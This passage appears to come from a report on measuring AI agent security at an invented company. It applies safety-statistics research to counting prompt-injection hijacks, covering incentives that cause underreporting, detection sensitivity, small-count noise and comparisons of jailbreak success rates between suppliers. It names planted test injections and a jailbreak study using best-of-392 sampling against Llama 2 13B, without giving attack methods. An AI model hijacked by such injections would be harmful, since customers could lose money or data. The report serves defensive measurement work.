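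Other studies leave the effect of rewards unclear. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reviewed 26 studies. Two tested whether incentive programmes affected injury reporting, and neither found an effect. Only one of the two examined rewards for low injury counts, and it relied on the impressions of nurses in two states. Several of the experts GAO interviewed still believed such rewards discourage reporting, especially when a whole team loses its prize over one injury.

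ENR's *Construction Injuries Still Are Under-Reported* describes a survey of 135 plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters, 27% of whom had at some point left an injury unreported. Some of these workers said they feared losing an incentive, but 72% said the injury was too small to report.

The people who classify injuries can come under pressure too. According to the magazine Workforce, more than half of the occupational health practitioners in an earlier GAO survey felt pressure from employers to play down injuries or illnesses. An analyst deciding whether a leaked address counts as an incident could face the same pressure from a manager whose bonus depends on the incident count.

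Researchers have also asked whether zero policies reduce serious harm, which is harder to hide than a minor injury. Sherratt and Dainty (2017), in *UK construction safety*, compared four years of accident data for large contractors with and without such policies. They found that serious accidents were slightly more common under zero policies, but urged caution about the result.

Neucom's *Observations on Zero Harm* (2020), a critique by an accident-investigation firm, reports that nine contractors with zero policies had about 7 deaths or major injuries per £1 billion of turnover, and eleven without them had about 6. A gap that small could be due to chance. Neucom also objects that Sherratt and Dainty sorted the companies by what their websites claimed, without checking how each one managed its sites. The comparison doesn't establish that zero policies cause accidents or give any sign that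 they prevent them.

The research most clearly warns the invented company against punishment. If an analyst expects trouble for confirming an incident, the count will probably fall whether or not security improves. The evidence that a zero target lowers the count without punishment is much weaker. Underreporting could still be worse for hijacks than for injuries, because an injured carpenter knows about the injury, while a hijack can stay unknown without anyone hiding it if nobody looks. No published study appears to have measured this effect for AI security incidents.

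### Zero as an aim

There is still a good case for a target of zero incidents. It tells everyone what the company intends, whereas any higher target seems to permit some incidents. If the company set a target of five leaked customer records a year, its staff might reasonably conclude that leaking five records was acceptable. It is also easy to hold people to zero, because someone has to explain every incident. Neucom argues that no level of suffering is acceptable and that an organisation-wide commitment to a suitably defined zero is the only way to approach safety, provided effective risk management supports it.

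Aiming for zero incidents doesn't motivate everyone. Sherratt (2014) notes in *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry* that such programmes may strengthen some people's commitment but make others feel detached, because they think the goal is unattainable in a high-risk industry. Security staff who know that nobody can eliminate prompt injection could easily become detached too.

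The company can keep an aim of zero harm, such as no customer losing money or data because someone hijacked an agent, and judge its staff on other measures. Those measures should cover work that staff control, and staff shouldn't be able to improve them by looking less carefully for incidents. Dark Reading's *For Real Security, Don't Let Failure Be Your Measure of Success* suggests asking how likely a company would be to detect each common attack. The company can use its planted injections to estimate this.

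Staff can game these measures too, so each one needs a safeguard. The targets here are invented.

| Staff measure | Target by December | How staff could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running versions tested | Rise from 24% to 80% | Run a ten-minute test on everything | Set a minimum test for each type of system |
| Overdue findings with a successful retest | Rise from 45% to 90% | Have managers accept the risk instead | Keep accepted risks in the denominator |
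| Planted hijacks confirmed | Rise from 40% to 60% | Plant attacks that are easy to catch | Let outside testers choose the attacks |
| Time from first alert or complaint to a decision | At most 5 working days | Close cases without investigating | Have a second person recheck 20 closed cases a month |

Nobody should lose a bonus because of a confirmed incident. The company can still hold a developer responsible for careless work, such as releasing a refund tool without the required test, whether or not an attacker ever used the tool.

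### Reading changes over time

Suppose the company confirms 4 hijacks in one year and 9 in the next, after better monitoring raised its measured sensitivity from 20% to 60%. Dividing each count by that year's sensitivity gives an estimate of 20 hijacks in the first year and 15 in the second. A board that saw only the counts would think hijacks had more than doubled.

The counts are also too small to show that security improved. Even if the company knew both sensitivities exactly, the 95% intervals would run from about 5 to 51 hijacks in the first year and about 7 to 28 in the second. The company can fairly say that it now finds a larger share of its hijacks, but not that fewer are happening.

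The company could learn more by running the old monitoring beside the new for one quarter and investigating the alerts from both. If staff confirm 5 hijacks and the old monitoring flagged only 2 of them, the figure to compare with earlier quarters is 2. Similarly, if the company starts to count fraudulent payment addresses in replies as incidents, it should count one quarter's incidents under both the old and new definitions.

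Recent quarters look better than they were because their counts don't yet include incidents discovered late, such as the kettle leaks. The company should compare quarters at the same age, such as 90 days after each one ended, and label newer figures as provisional. It should also print the original figure beside the revised one so readers can see how much a first count usually grows.

Small counts can change a lot by chance alone. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, studied the rate of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which companies commonly use to judge safety. They concluded that these injuries occur almost entirely at random. In their example, a company has 1 injury in its first 200,000 hours and 2 in the next 200,000, and the increase is not statistically significant. They report more than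 3 trillion worker-hours of data, which is probably a misprint because it would take about 88 million full-time workers 17 years, but the example doesn't depend on that figure.

By the same kind of test, a company with 2 incidents in one quarter would need 10 in the next for the rise to be significant at the usual 5% level, assuming equal traffic and independent incidents. It should still investigate the third incident, because the cause of a single hijack can be worth fixing even without a trend.

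Past counts can be informative when there is enough data. According to SHP's *Safety Metrics*, US government research on mining found strong evidence, from a very large dataset, that such counts can predict future levels of fatal events. One company's handful of AI incidents provides far less data than the mining research had.

### Comparing suppliers and years

A buyer choosing between two suppliers' agents will want to compare their figures, and the company will want to compare this year's figures with last year's. Several things must match for either comparison to be valid.

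| What must match | In test results | In incident counts |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Success criterion, and whether the rate is per attempt or per scenario | Threshold for an incident, and the rule for grouping repeated attacks |
| Exposure | Tools, permissions, data and safeguards | Sessions, access to private data and, as far as anyone knows, attackers |
| Attack set | The same attacks, or the same adaptive attacker | The same planted attacks behind each sensitivity figure |
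| Effort | Attempts per scenario | Period covered, and time since it ended |

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how comparing success rates can mislead when the number of attempts differs. It examines a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own method of getting forbidden answers from Llama 2 13B and 31% for a rival method. The study counted its own method as successful if the best of 392 answers to a request was harmful, but the rival had only one answer per request. A method with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed about 98% of the time over 392 independent attempts, so the two percentages can't show which method is better.

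Even when two systems face the same number of attempts, their measured success rates can be skewed if the judge that decides whether each attack succeeded makes more errors on one system. Suppose 2% of attacks succeed against each of two agents, and the judge detects 90% of the successes against both. One agent often quotes the hostile email when it warns a customer, and the judge wrongly counts 3% of its failed attacks as successes, compared with 0.5% for the other agent. Real successes would add 1.8 percentage points to each measured rate, and the judge's false positives would add 2.9 points for the first agent and 0.5 for the second. The measured rates would be 4.7% and 2.3%, so the first agent would look about twice as easy to hijack. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system. A buyer can roughly estimate these errors by reading 50 apparent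 successes and 50 apparent failures from each agent.

Incident counts are harder to compare. If one supplier reports 1 incident in 2 million sessions and another reports 6 in 3 million, the difference could easily be due to chance, even if everything in the table matched. Hallowell and colleagues similarly conclude that comparing companies by injury rates, which at least follow one legal definition, is statistically invalid in nearly every practical circumstance.

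A buyer that scores suppliers on incident counts may also encourage them to find fewer incidents. GAO estimated that 38% of manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates when potential customers had asked for those rates, compared with 13% when they had not. Both estimates are imprecise, and larger firms were more likely to have such rewards, so the requests may not have caused the difference. But a supplier that could lose a contract over one reported incident has a reason to keep a high threshold for what counts as an incident.

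A buyer can't justify comparing two suppliers' incident counts if either supplier hasn't measured its sensitivity or won't disclose its definition of an incident. It also can't justify comparing their test results if the attack sets differ or either supplier withholds the number of attempts. In either case, the buyer should leave those figures out of its scoring and run its own test, with the same attacker making the same number of attempts against both agents. If it can't run a test, it can still compare what each supplier lets it inspect, such as raw test results and retest records.
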